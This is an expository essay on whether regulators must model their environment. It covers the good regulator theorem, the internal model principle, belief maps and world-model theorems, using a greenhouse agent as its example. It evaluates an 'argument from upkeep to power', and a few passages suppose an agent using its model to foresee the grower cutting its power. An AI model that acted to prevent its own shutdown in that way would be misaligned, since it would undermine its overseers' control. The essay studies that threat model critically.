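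This version also ranks cleaning up the rubbish above doing nothing. If a clean day is worth 1 and a filthy day 0, cleaning has an expected utility of 0.9, compared with 0 for doing nothing.

Wentworth wasn't sure whether the same result held for entropy, because a regulator that minimizes entropy can't treat each reading separately. Suppose an agent with a perfect sensor turned the vent north whenever it was facing north or east, and south otherwise. Given any one reading, the vent's final direction would be completely predictable. Over all the readings, however, the vent would end up facing north half the time and south the other half, which is 1 bit of entropy.

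Harwood (2025), in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, proved that the result does hold. Suppose that on one particular reading a regulator chooses action 1 with probability q and action 2 otherwise, while its responses to all other readings stay fixed. Let P₁ be the distribution of outcomes, over all readings, that would result if it always chose action 1 on that reading, and let P₂ be the same for action 2. The regulator's actual distribution is the mixture qP₁ + (1 − q)P₂. The entropy of a mixture is never less than the weighted average of the entropies of its parts:

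H(qP₁ + (1 − q)P₂) ≥ qH(P₁) + (1 − q)H(P₂).

The two sides are equal only if P₁ and P₂ are the same. If they differ, at least one of the fixed choices gives lower entropy than the coin toss. If they are the same, the coin toss adds complexity without lowering entropy. So the simplest optimal regulator always gives the same response to the same reading. Because P₁ and P₂ already include the effects of all the other readings, the difficulty that worried Wentworth doesn't arise.

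A similar argument shows that the action depends only on the posterior. If two readings give the same posterior, responding to them differently is like merging them into one reading and choosing the response at random, which either raises the entropy or leaves it unchanged.

Harwood's proof doesn't need Conant and Ashby's assumption that all optimal regulators produce the same distribution, so it covers the vent that could be held steady in any of four directions. It also allows chance to affect the outcome, so it applies to the construction with the coin flips. A commenter on the post complained that it still judges regulators only by how steady they keep the outcome. Harwood replied that a thermostat could average 25 degrees by spreading the temperature evenly between −25 and 75, but a better one would keep it close to 25.

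*The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) departs further from the original. It treats the world and the regulator as two deterministic programs that interact for a fixed number of steps, and uses algorithmic information theory, which measures complexity by program length.

### Behaviour and structure

Wentworth's and Harwood's repairs bring the theorem closer to what people usually mean by a model. A regulator that responds to the posterior responds to exactly what its data imply about the system. But as Harwood stresses, these results concern the regulator's behaviour, meaning which actions follow which inputs. Its internal structure can be anything that produces that behaviour.

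Two agents could control the vent in the first table equally well. One has a list with four entries: for north do nothing, for east make three quarter turns, for south two and for west one. The other tries each turn in a simulation of the vent and picks the one that ends at north. Their actions are identical, so Conant and Ashby's theorem applies equally to both. So do the repaired versions, which establish only that each agent is *equivalent* to one that first works out the probabilities and then acts on them. *thoughts on the good regulator theorem* makes the point in mathematical terms, noting that a function is just a set of ordered pairs and so has no knowledge of anything.

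Conant and Ashby went further in their discussion, writing that successful regulation implies that a "sufficiently similar model must have been built", whether someone built it deliberately or it developed as the regulator improved. This is true of the simplest optimal regulators in their sense of "model", but the four-entry list and the agent that always releases the latch also count as models in that sense. The theorem also doesn't cover how a regulator comes to behave well. An engineer could have written the list, or the agent could have arrived at it by trial and error.

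We need further assumptions to draw conclusions about what is inside a regulator. Wentworth's post adds such assumptions and goes on to prove a stronger theorem, for regulators that must store information before its use is known. Virgo and colleagues instead treat a model as something an observer attributes to a regulator based on its behaviour.

The difference between the list and the simulation matters for the argument about AI. If a hinge rusts so that the vent turns half as far as it should, the list is wrong until someone rewrites it. An agent with a simulation could change one number and work out new turns. It could also use the simulation to predict what would happen if the grower locked the vent or cut off the agent's power.

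## Can a regulator succeed without a model?

A household thermostat is even simpler than an agent with a four-entry list. It switches the heating on when its sensor reads below one temperature and off when the sensor reads above another. A commenter on *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* thought this showed that regulators don't need models, because a thermostat holds a room at whatever temperature the user chooses "without modelling or learning anything". The commenter also objected that the theorem doesn't include time and that its regulator gets no feedback on its actions. Harwood agreed that the theorem is of little use to control engineers. For systems that change continuously, he recommended the internal model principle, a similar result from control theory.

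The thermostat's designer arguably had a model, since they needed to know that heaters warm rooms and that this heater was strong enough. But none of that knowledge has to go into the device. If a lamp beside the sensor made it read 5 degrees too high, the thermostat would keep the room 5 degrees too cold and could not detect the error.

Research on artificial life, which studies lifelike behaviour by building it, offers more examples. The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg imagined a cart with two light sensors, each wired to the wheel on the opposite side. A lamp on the left makes the right wheel turn faster, so the cart steers towards the lamp without a map of the room. The roboticist Rodney Brooks similarly argued for building real robots that use the world as its own model. Virgo and colleagues cite Braitenberg's vehicles and Randall Beer's simulated agents as apparent counterexamples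 to Conant and Ashby's (1970) claim that regulators must be models.

Whether they really are counterexamples depends on what counts as a model.

### The internal model principle

Let x be the greenhouse's temperature minus 20 degrees, u the heating above or below its usual level, and d the effect of the weather. Suppose that

dx/dt = −x + u + d,

with time in hours. The −x term means that any deviation shrinks by itself once its cause has gone. If d stays at 1 and the heating doesn't change, the greenhouse settles 1 degree too warm.

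An *integral controller* follows the rule

du/dt = −x.

The controller keeps lowering the heating while the greenhouse is too warm and raising it while the greenhouse is too cold. The heating can settle only when x = 0, and at that point u = −d. The controller therefore cancels any constant disturbance exactly. It never measures the disturbance, and it would respond the same way to a cold spell and a broken pane.

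It does less well if the disturbance keeps changing. Suppose d is a sine wave with an amplitude of 1 and a frequency of ω radians per hour. Without control, the temperature swings with an amplitude of 1/√(1 + ω²). With integral control, the amplitude is

ω / √((1 − ω²)² + ω²).

At a frequency of 0.1, or one cycle every 63 hours, integral control reduces the swing from about 1.00 degrees to 0.10. At a frequency of 1, or one cycle every 6.3 hours, it increases the swing from 0.71 degrees to 1.00, because the heating is then a quarter of a cycle out of step with the weather.

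Adding an oscillator to the controller solves this problem. The heating becomes u = p + v, where p is the integral part and v comes from the oscillator:

dp/dt = −x, dv/dt = w − x, dw/dt = −v.

When x is zero, p stays constant, while v and w continue to trace sine waves of frequency 1 by themselves. The initial errors adjust the wave's size and timing until it exactly cancels the weather.

For each of these controllers and one more, the table shows how far the temperature departs from 20 degrees once it has settled into a pattern.

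| Disturbance of size 1 | No control | Integral | Integral plus oscillator | Proportional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Constant** | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| **Frequency 0.1** | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| **Frequency 1** | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.10 |
| **Frequency 2** | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.10 |

If x stays at zero, the first equation implies that u = −d, so the heating must exactly cancel the weather from then on. But the controller's only input is x, which now gives it no information, so it must be able to generate −d by itself. An *internal model* is a part of the controller that does this by reproducing the dynamics of the disturbance. The integral part models any constant disturbance, and the oscillator models any disturbance that swings at a frequency of 1, which explains the zeros.

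The control theorists Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved a general version, the internal model principle, in 1976. It covers both disturbances and reference signals, such as a target temperature that changes through the day. According to *The Algorithmic Regulator*, the classical result assumes that the *plant* (the thing under control) and the source of the outside signals both follow linear equations that don't change over time. The controller must also eliminate the error completely, even if the plant differs slightly from what its designer expected. Engineers have extended the principle to many nonlinear systems, but a controller for those systems doesn't always need an internal model.

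Even where the principle applies, the controller needs to model only the disturbance's pattern. The oscillator contains no information about whether the swings come from passing clouds or a neighbour's boiler, and it couldn't predict what would happen if someone cut the power.

### Exact and approximate regulation

The *proportional* controller in the last column has no internal model. It sets u = −9x, so its heating depends only on the current temperature. It has no memory and can't generate a pattern by itself, yet it keeps the temperature within about 0.1 degrees of the target for every disturbance in the table. It would do the same for any other disturbance between −1 and 1, however irregular.

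The grower allows 2 degrees either way. Under this rule, a strong enough heater and cooler could keep the greenhouse in range against disturbances of up to 20 degrees. Staying within a range is easier than eliminating the error, so the principle doesn't imply that an agent with a maintenance goal needs an internal model. The rule does require quick reactions. If the heating responded 12 minutes late, the corrections would overshoot and the temperature swings would grow.

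An on/off thermostat also regulates only approximately. *The Algorithmic Regulator* notes that such a thermostat makes the temperature cycle within a band and lacks the integral part that exact regulation would require. The thermostat is therefore consistent with the internal model principle, which applies only to controllers that eliminate the error.

A slightly wrong model can still help. The controller with an oscillator tuned to a frequency of 1 leaves an error of 0.02 degrees when the weather swings at a frequency of 1.01, and 0.19 degrees at 1.1. At 2, it leaves an error of 0.77 degrees, which is worse than doing nothing.

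In *Regulation without calibration*, Sepulchre, Cecconi and colleagues (2025) see this need for tuning as the main obstacle to wider use of the principle. Integral control avoids this need because one rule can cancel a constant signal of any size. They think this is why most industrial controllers use it. More complicated signals require more precise models. For example, to make one pendulum copy another exactly, their controller needs the stiffness and friction coefficients of the pendulum being copied. In a changing environment, such values may not stay fixed. A controller can estimate them as it runs, but this tends to make it less robust.

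They propose regulating *events* instead of whole trajectories. For a pendulum, an event might be the moment it passes through the vertical, and many different swings can produce the same sequence of these moments. They draw on a 1995 experiment in which neuroscientists stimulated the same brain cell 25 times. When the current was constant, the timing of the cell's spikes soon varied from trial to trial. When the current fluctuated in the same irregular way each time, the spikes came at nearly the same moments. On their account, the irregular current kept resynchronizing the cell, so the timing was reliable even though the cell and its conditions varied.

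Sepulchre and colleagues acknowledge that no theory of event regulation exists yet, but their proposal fits the greenhouse, where the grower cares whether the temperature crosses 18 or 22 degrees and not about its exact path in between.

### What the principle assumes

*A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) restates a later version of the principle that doesn't require linear equations. It defines system A as a model of system B if each state of B corresponds to a state of A, and this correspondence continues to hold as both systems change over time. A display of the day of the week models a calendar in this sense. Many dates correspond to Tuesday, but whenever the calendar advances a day, so does the display.

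They identify four assumptions:

1. The environment produces disturbances and affects the plant, but neither the plant nor the controller affects the environment. The controller can observe the plant's full state.
2. Wherever the whole system starts, it eventually reaches the target states and stays there.
3. Once it is there, the controller runs by itself, and its next state no longer depends on the plant.
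4. Once it is there, each state of the environment occurs with exactly one state of the plant and controller.

The first three assumptions imply that the controller models the whole system, including the plant and itself. The traditional conclusion that it models the environment also requires the fourth.

Baltieri and colleagues find the fourth assumption hard to justify in practice. The third assumption is also strong. Their main example of a controller that violates it closely resembles the greenhouse agent. If the target is a range and the disturbances are noisy, a feedback controller must keep reacting even while the variable is inside the range.

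The first assumption matters for the argument about power. A greenhouse agent can't control the weather, but it has some control over visitors, suppliers and the grower. This version of the principle doesn't cover an agent that can influence the sources of its disturbances.

### Regulating sets and beliefs

Virgo and colleagues prove a theorem that covers every successful regulator in their framework, including the thermostat. In this framework, time passes in steps and nothing is random. At each step, the agent's state determines its action, the action changes the environment, and a sensor reading then changes the agent's state.

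The good set G consists of pairs (x, y), where x is now the state of the agent and y the state of the environment. A *regulating set* R is a nonempty subset of G that the system never leaves if it starts there. An agent is a good regulator if such a set exists. This is a modest standard, since the agent may fail from any starting point outside R.

Suppose the greenhouse warms by 1 degree an hour when the heater is on and cools by 1 degree an hour when it is off. The thermostat switches on if the new temperature is 19 or below, switches off if it is 21 or above, and otherwise stays as it is. The system can then cycle through

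(on, 19) → (on, 20) → (off, 21) → (off, 20) → (on, 19).

These four pairs form a regulating set, because the cycle never leaves them and every temperature is between 18 and 22.

To turn the regulating set into beliefs, we list the temperatures that occur in it with each state of the thermostat:

ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in R}.

This function ψ is the *belief map*. In the example, ψ(on) = {19, 20} and ψ(off) = {20, 21}. An observer can therefore treat the thermostat as believing that the temperature is 19 or 20 when it is on, and 20 or 21 when it is off.

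The interpretation is valid only if the beliefs change as a reasonable person's would. Someone who knows that the heater is on and the temperature is 19 or 20 can infer that the temperature will next be 20 or 21. If the sensor then reads 21, only 21 remains possible. The thermostat switches off, and its new belief, "20 or 21", includes the right answer. This belief is less precise than it could be, but Virgo and colleagues allow an agent to forget information, as long as it doesn't rule out a state that its earlier belief and the new reading leave open.

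They also define a *normative map*, φ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in G}, which lists the environment states that count as success when the agent is in state x. In the example, φ(on) and φ(off) both contain the temperatures from 18 to 22. An agent is a *subjective* good regulator if its beliefs change consistently, it always believes it is succeeding, and its beliefs are non-empty in at least one state.

The theorem is that an agent is a good regulator if and only if it is a subjective good regulator, when we derive the two maps from R and G in this way. The proof matches the two definitions part by part:

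- The system never leaves R if and only if the beliefs change consistently. Both conditions require that if (x, y) is in R, the next environment state is among those that the agent's next state allows.
- R is non-empty if and only if some state of the agent has a non-empty belief.
- R lies inside G if and only if every belief ψ(x) lies inside φ(x).

Unlike Baltieri and colleagues' version of the internal model principle, the theorem doesn't require the agent to observe the whole plant or to run by itself once it has succeeded. It also covers an animal that regulates its own body temperature, and the beliefs are still about its environment.

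This generality limits what the theorem can show. The beliefs redescribe the regulating set, so the theorem can't identify anything a regulator needs beyond succeeding. A designer who already had a working thermostat would get the belief map without building anything more.

### The doorstop

Virgo and colleagues illustrate this with a doorstop. It has one state, one action and one possible sensor reading, so it can have only one belief, which never changes. That belief is, in effect, that the door is in one of the states the doorstop can maintain. The theorem applies, but however complicated the modelled environment is, the model is trivial because nothing about it depends on what the doorstop is doing. The vent's spring latch would have a trivial model for the same reason.

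Virgo and colleagues contrast the doorstop with a detective, who finds clues and questions witnesses until only one suspect remains. The detective's state changes with the evidence, so the theorem should attribute beliefs that reflect what the detective has learned about the case. Braitenberg's vehicles fall in between, because they respond to their surroundings but also depend on them to produce much of their behavior. Virgo and colleagues don't yet have a measure of how trivial a model is.

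For this reason, they reject Conant and Ashby's practical lesson that an engineer should always start by building a model. For example, someone who wants to keep a door open can buy a doorstop without building a model first.

### The observer's part

An observer has to decide which system is the agent, what it is trying to do and how it is succeeding. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this kind of attitude the *intentional stance*, in which we explain what something does by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals.

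The beliefs an observer attributes to the thermostat depend on which regulating set the observer chooses, even though the device behaves the same way. The four pairs in its cycle form one such set. The largest set also includes (on, 18), (on, 21), (off, 19) and (off, 22), since the system enters the cycle from each of them without leaving the range. With this set, when the thermostat is on, the observer interprets it as believing that the temperature is between 18 and 21, and when it is off, between 19 and 22.

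The choice of interpretation isn't arbitrary, because only some interpretations fit how the thermostat behaves. If the heater were broken, no set of beliefs we attributed to the thermostat would make it a good regulator. But being able to describe an AI agent as having beliefs about its environment doesn't help us much in judging whether it could foresee an attempt to switch it off. For that, we need to know whether those beliefs would change in the right way when the agent encountered evidence of such an attempt.

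Baltieri and colleagues connect this idea of belief to the internal model principle. They show that whenever a system running by itself has a model in their sense, an observer can also interpret it as carrying out *Bayesian filtering*, which means updating beliefs about a hidden, changing state as evidence comes in. Their version tracks which states are possible and ignores their probabilities. The filtering is very simple, because the beliefs change over time but new observations never affect them. Similarly, a tide table predicts the sea level at each hour without new measurements, so it can't account for a storm.

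So belief maps are the more general notion. They include the tide table's fixed predictions as well as the detective's response to evidence.

### Shared information

*The Algorithmic Regulator* defines a model as information that a regulator and its world share, a definition that doesn't depend on an observer. It measures complexity by K, the length in bits of the shortest program that prints a record, so a thousand identical readings have a much lower K than a thousand unpredictable ones.

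Let W be the program for the world and R the program for the regulator. The information they share is

M(W:R) = K(W) + K(R) − K(W,R),

which is the number of bits we save by describing them together. The benefit of regulation is the gap Δ, the complexity of the output when the regulator is off minus its complexity when it is on.

The main theorem concerns someone who sees the regulated output and wonders which world and regulator produced it. It assumes that, before any evidence, each additional bit in a program halves its probability. For any particular pair with a gap of Δ, the probability given the output is then at most

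C × 2^(M(W:R) − Δ),

where C is a constant.

The proof has three steps. First, given an output x, the probability of a pair is about 2^(K(x) − K(W,R)), because pairs with longer descriptions are less likely. Second, the world's program alone can produce the unregulated output, so K(W) is at least about as large as that output's complexity. Third, replacing K(W,R) with K(W) + K(R) − M(W:R) makes the exponent at most M(W:R) − Δ − K(R), apart from a constant. Dropping K(R) then gives the bound. If the gap is 2,000 bits and W and R share only 50, the pair's probability is therefore at most C × 2⁻¹⁹⁵⁰.

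The theorem limits the probability of each pair of regulator and world separately, and there can be a great many pairs. It therefore may not support the conclusion *The Algorithmic Regulator* draws from it, that a very effective regulator almost certainly shares a lot of information with its world.

The vent with the latch shows that a large gap is not enough to rule out a regulator with almost no model. Suppose the wind leaves the vent facing one of four directions, unpredictably, every hour for 1,000 hours. Without regulation, the record takes about 2,000 bits to describe. A regulator that releases the latch every hour makes the vent face north every time, so the gap is close to 2,000 bits, yet this regulator shares almost no information with the wind. The theorem is correct that any one wind record, paired with this regulator, has a probability of around 2⁻²⁰⁰⁰. But there are 4¹⁰⁰⁰ = 2²⁰⁰⁰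 possible wind records, nearly all about equally complex, so these pairs have a combined probability that doesn't shrink as the number of hours grows.

The framework also assumes that nothing outside the two deterministic programs interferes with them. No algorithm can calculate K exactly, so researchers would have to estimate it with file compressors.

When a regulator shares information with its world, the amount is the same in both directions. If the thermostat contains a model of the greenhouse in this sense, the greenhouse contains an equally large model of the thermostat. The amount of shared information also doesn't show whether the regulator can use it to predict anything.

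### Three senses of "model"

| Result | What counts as a model | Does an on/off thermostat have one? |
|---|---|---|
| **Internal model principle** | A part of the controller that can reproduce the disturbance's pattern by itself | No, but it doesn't regulate exactly |
| **Virgo and colleagues** | Beliefs that an observer can consistently attribute to the agent | Yes, but with only two different beliefs |
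| ***The Algorithmic Regulator*** | Information that the regulator and its world share | Yes, but very little |

The commenter was therefore right about thermostats in the usual engineering sense of "model". A thermostat does have a model under the other two definitions, but mainly because they require so little.

The argument from upkeep to power requires the agent to have a *world model*, an approximation of how the environment responds to its actions that is accurate enough to plan with. None of the three results shows that keeping a greenhouse between 18 and 22 degrees requires one. The internal model principle comes closest to describing real machinery inside a controller, but an integrator or an oscillator can't compare plans. Theorems that derive world models apply to agents that can achieve many goals, and the grower has given this agent only one.

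## When does holding a variable steady require a model of more of the environment?

A thermostat can regulate the temperature of a greenhouse using a single thermometer inside it. An agent would need more than that only if information from further away improved its results, and it would need a model only if it had to remember that information or reason from it. The third step of the argument from upkeep to power, that varied disturbances force a regulator to model more and more of its surroundings, therefore holds only under these conditions.

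### Sensing the cause

Conant and Ashby gave one reason for a regulator to sense more than the variable it holds steady, which is that it can then respond before the variable changes. A cow has a centre in its brain that makes the muscles and liver generate more heat when its blood cools. If this were its only mechanism, the cow couldn't respond until its blood had cooled. But when an experimenter puts a sensitive thermometer in the cow's brain and blows ice-cold air past it, the temperature rises without falling first, because the cow senses the cold at its skin and reacts before its blood can cool. The centre that responds to blood temperature is normally only a reserve.

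Conant and Ashby concluded that error-controlled regulation (feedback) always leaves some deviation, whereas cause-controlled regulation (feedforward) can in principle leave none. Even the integral controller cancels a constant disturbance only after the temperature has moved.

How much an outdoor sensor helps the agent depends on timing. Suppose the heater takes an hour to have any effect but can then stop any further cooling, and the greenhouse is at 20 degrees when a cold front arrives. If the front cools the greenhouse by 1 degree an hour, an agent with only an indoor thermometer lets the temperature fall to 19, which is within the range. At 3 degrees an hour, the temperature falls to 17, which is out of range. An agent that learned of the front an hour earlier could have started the heater in time. The sensor therefore helps only with disturbances that can push the temperature out of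 range faster than the agent can respond, and a quick enough heater would make it unnecessary.

Sensing causes also has a drawback, because the agent needs a sensor for each cause and must know how strongly each one affects the temperature. The indoor thermometer registers the effect of a cold spell, a broken pane or an open door, whereas a weather station registers only the cold spell. In the equation from the last section, dx/dt = −x + u + d, an agent that sets the heating to u = −d holds the temperature exactly on target. If it underestimates d by a tenth, a disturbance of 10 degrees leaves the greenhouse 1 degree off target, and without an indoor thermometer the agent never finds out. Like the cow, the agent can combine the two methods. Adding the proportional rule, so that u = −0.9d − 9x, cuts the error to 0.1 degrees.

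The cow still doesn't model the weather. It reacts to cold skin without knowing where the air came from. Cause-controlled regulation widens what a regulator senses much more than what it models.

Conant and Ashby mentioned that if the statistics of the system change slowly, the best rule changes with them, so the regulator needs a "time-varying model". This matters for a job with no end date. A heating rule that suits a new greenhouse in October may be wrong in March, when the glass is dirty and the seals have worn. To revise its rule, the agent must keep some information about the past.

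### Remembering for a problem not yet known

In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth works out how much a regulator must retain when it receives information in two stages. The regulator first receives information X and stores a summary of it, M. A second input, Y, then determines which problem the regulator has to solve, and the regulator picks its action using only M and Y. Under certain conditions, the smallest M that still allows the best choice every time is the posterior distribution over the system's states given X.

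Suppose the greenhouse agent reads a forecast every evening. The forecast puts the chance of frost at 10%, 30%, 60% or 90%, each equally often. A frost would destroy £100 worth of plants unless the heater runs all night. If heating always costs £50, the agent should heat whenever the chance of frost is above 50%. It needs to remember only "heat" or "don't heat", which is 1 bit.

Now suppose the fuel supplier announces the price at midnight, when the forecast is no longer available, and the night's heating may cost anything from nothing to £100. For any two forecasts, there is a price at which the agent should heat under one but not the other. At £75, for example, it should heat if the forecast was 90% but not if it was 60%. It therefore needs 2 bits of memory to record which of the four forecasts it read. It can still forget the forecaster's name and the weather map.

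The general proof works like Wentworth's simpler repair. Values of X with the same posterior have the same best responses, so the smallest memory stores them as the same state. If two values give different posteriors, their best responses differ for some value of Y, so the memory must store them as different states. Each memory state therefore corresponds to exactly one posterior.

The theorem has four conditions:

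1. The regulator makes the best decisions possible, judged by expected utility.
2. Information arrives in at least two stages, and the regulator has to keep what it learned earlier until it acts.
3. Storing information is costly, so the regulator keeps as little as it can.
4. For any two different posteriors, at least one later input calls for different responses.

Unlike the results on mapping models, this theorem describes the regulator's internal memory, though that memory can encode the posterior in any form. A commenter on Wentworth's post took the theorem to imply that neural networks trained on complex, open-ended tasks will build and use internal models of their environments. The theorem supports this claim only loosely, because trained networks don't make perfect decisions or store only the minimum information needed.

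Varied disturbances can serve as Y, but variety alone doesn't make a model necessary. The right response to draughts, open doors and broken panes is more heat, and the thermometer shows how much, so nothing the agent learned earlier changes what it should do. But in a power cut, the agent could start the generator or pull insulating covers over the plants, and the better choice may depend on how much fuel is left and how long the cold will last. If it learned these things hours ago and can't check them in the dark, it needs to have remembered them, though it doesn't need to remember the fuel level if it can read the gauge at any time.

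A disturbance therefore adds to what the agent must remember only if the best response depends on something the agent learned earlier and can't look up again. When few disturbances meet this condition, the memory can be much coarser than the full posterior, as it was when heating always cost £50. The posterior itself covers only the states that matter to the outcome, so an agent can remember a 60% chance of frost without knowing how cold fronts form.

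### Agents with many goals

A posterior describes what state the system is in, but planning also requires knowing what each action would do. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that an agent with sufficiently general abilities must have this knowledge.

The environment is assumed to have a finite number of states. When the agent takes action a in state s, the environment moves to state s′ with a fixed probability P. The agent can see the state, and it can eventually get from any state to any other. A world model is an estimate of all these probabilities with limited error.

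A simple goal in this framework is a set of states or actions to reach *now*, *next* or *eventually*. Composite goals combine simple ones in sequence or as alternatives, and the *depth* of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a faulty machine through a series of actions or find an engineer and report the fault.

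The agent receives a goal and responds with actions. It has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable. With δ = 0.1, for instance, it must succeed at least 72% of the time at a goal that the best agent achieves 80% of the time. The theorem is that the agent's choices alone are enough to estimate every transition probability with an error of at most

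√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The proof describes how an observer could extract the estimate. Let P be the chance that an hour of heating takes the greenhouse from 17 degrees to 18. The observer offers the agent two options, and the agent's first action commits it to one of them. Both require it to try heating from 17 degrees ten times. Under one option, the agent succeeds if the temperature reaches 18 in at most k of those tries. Under the other, it succeeds if that happens in more than k. The observer repeats the offer with increasing values of k.

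If P is 0.7, the chance of at most six successes in ten trials is 35%, and the chance of at most seven is 62%. The best agent therefore switches to "at most k" when k reaches 7. An observer who sees it switch there can infer that P is between about 0.64 and 0.74. A less reliable agent may switch too early or too late, but δ limits how far off it can be. More trials make the estimate more precise but also make the goal deeper. With ten trials, the depth is 21.

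The table shows the largest possible error when P is 0.5.

| Failure rate | Depth 11 | Depth 101 | Depth 1,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **δ = 0.1** | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| **δ = 0.9** | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.07 |

An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best one must still encode an accurate model if its goals are long enough. But the bound on the model's error is weak for rare events. At depth 101 with δ = 0.1, the error for an event with a probability of 0.001 can be 0.0047, nearly five times the probability itself. Reducing the bound to 0.001 would take goals of depth about 2,200. Richens and colleagues note that an imperfect agent may never have to learn some unlikely transitions. The argument from upkeep to power relies heavily on such unlikely events.

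The result also fails for *myopic* agents, which pursue only goals that their next action must achieve. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to reach each target, but not how likely that action is to succeed. If every action had the same effects, any choice would be optimal whatever the probabilities were, so an observer could learn nothing about them from the agent's choices. A greenhouse agent is myopic if it picks whichever setting is most likely to keep the next hour's temperature in range. This works well as long as one hour's choice doesn't spoil later ones. It can fail if the heater has a limited store of fuel, because heating the greenhouse in the evening may use up fuel the agent needs before dawn.

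Richens and colleagues tested their method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action had at most five possible outcomes in any state. They trained ten agents on each amount of experience, from 500 to 10,000 random steps, then used a simplified version of the method to estimate the probabilities of those outcomes from the agents' choices. The average error was 0.171 with 500 steps and goals of depth 10, and 0.031 with 10,000 steps and depths of 200 or more. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents mastered goals of greater depth n.

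These agents planned with explicit models learned from experience, so the experiment shows that the method can recover a model from an agent that has one. The experiment does not test whether an agent trained without an explicit model would acquire one, and only the theorem bears on that question.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) relaxes several of the assumptions. The agent may choose at random, provided that δ is below ½. This limit is needed because an agent that tossed a coin between the two alternatives would always do at least half as well as the best agent, yet its choices would reveal nothing about the environment. For agents that don't randomize, simpler questions are enough. For example, if an agent would rather bet on three failures in a row than on one success, but would rather bet on one success than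 on four failures in a row, the probability of success must be between about 0.28 and 0.32 if its choices are optimal.

Cifuentes also covers agents that can't see the true state, but their goals still refer to that state, so an agent can succeed without realizing it. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, it may not need to know the underlying world at all. A grower who checks only the thermometer's display has set such a goal.

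### One goal, indefinitely

Unlike the goals in these theorems, the grower's instruction is a single goal and has the form "always". Richens and colleagues list "always" among the standard operators of the logic they use, but build their goals only from "now", "next" and "eventually".

Putting a time limit on the job removes one of these differences. Staying in range every hour for 100 hours is a sequence of depth 100, so it belongs to the paper's class of goals. But competence at this goal alone doesn't imply competence at the questions in the proof. A thermostat might hold the range for 100 hours, but it can't respond to a request to reach 18 degrees at most seven times in ten.

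Without a time limit, the overall chance of failure doesn't distinguish better agents from worse ones. Suppose even the best agent has a 0.1% chance of letting the variable leave its range in any hour. Its chance of lasting 10,000 hours is about 1 in 22,000, and its chance of lasting for ever is zero. Every other agent's chance of lasting for ever is also zero, so all agents score the same on this measure.

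*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) studies an agent with a single goal and comes closest to the grower's case. The agent maximizes a fixed reward that depends on the state. For the grower, this reward could be higher whenever the greenhouse is in range. The agent can maximize the total reward over a set period, the discounted total or the average over unlimited time. It is optimal, sees the full state and always takes the same action in the same state. If there are n states and m actions, an observer who starts out knowing nothing about the environment learns exactly n log₂ m bits about it from the agent's policy.

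The proof counts the possible policies, of which there are mⁿ if each of n states allows m choices. Swapping the effects of two actions in an environment swaps which policy is best, so each policy is best in an equal share of all possible environments. Ties are too rare to affect the total. Learning which policy is best therefore narrows the possible environments to 1/mⁿ of the original set, which is n log₂ m bits of information.

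For 20 states and 5 actions, that comes to about 46 bits. The environment has 20 × 5 × 19 = 1,900 independent transition probabilities, so the policy provides only about a fortieth of a bit for each. In a greenhouse whose only states are "in range" and "out of range", the best policy identifies the better action in each state, but not how much better it is. If the policy is to heat when the greenhouse is out of range, heating is more likely than venting to bring it back, but the chances could be 90% against 80% or 90% against 10%.

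The count measures how much an observer with no prior knowledge could learn, which can differ from how much the agent has to represent. A policy of taking the same action in every state provides as many bits as any other. If the description of the greenhouse includes which of 100 songs is on the radio, there are 2,000 states and the count rises to about 4,600 bits. An observer who already knew that the songs make no difference would still learn only 46 bits. Harwood and colleagues make no claim about what form the information takes inside the agent.

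A single goal thus implies only a partial model. Deliberately making a model partial can also be useful. In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) use large language models to build partial world models based on *affordances*, the actions that a situation makes possible. They aim to make search more efficient for agents that learn from rewards. A greenhouse agent with a heater, a vent and a screen might similarly predict the effects of those three devices and little else.

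### When one task contains many

A maintenance goal can still generate other goals. When the heater breaks, the greenhouse agent, like the maintenance robot, must either repair the machine or find an engineer. To choose well, it has to compare its chances of success with each option. If many things can break and each takes several steps to fix, the agent faces a range of goals even though the grower gave it only one.

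An agent may also need a fuller model when its environment changes. Richens and Everitt (2024) showed that an agent that can adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of it. Richens and colleagues distinguish their own result from this earlier one, and show that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals. Suppose temperature and humidity rise and fall together in the greenhouse. An agent can predict both without knowing which drives the other. If the grower then installs a dehumidifier, which changes the humidity directly, the agent has to know whether the temperature will follow. Upkeep in a changing world is more like this case than like pursuing many different goals, but the earlier result requires a wide range of changes, and most greenhouses see only a few.

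*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) provides the most useful way to tell how much of the environment a given task requires an agent to model. The agent's tasks are bets on what it will observe after a series of actions, for example whether the greenhouse will be above 18 degrees at dawn if the heater runs all night. Nayebi requires only that the agent do well on average over these bets. The agent may choose at random and see only part of the environment.

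If an outcome has a probability of ½ + m or ½ − m, an agent that makes the wrong bet a fraction w of the time has a regret of

w × 4m / (1 + 2m),

measured as a proportion of the best possible score. When the dawn temperature has a 90% chance of being above 18, always betting the wrong way gives a regret of 0.89. An agent with a regret of 0.05 on such bets can therefore be wrong at most about 6% of the time. When the chance is 51%, being wrong every time costs only 0.04. Good performance implies that the agent can tell apart situations with clearly different prospects, but it implies little about close calls.

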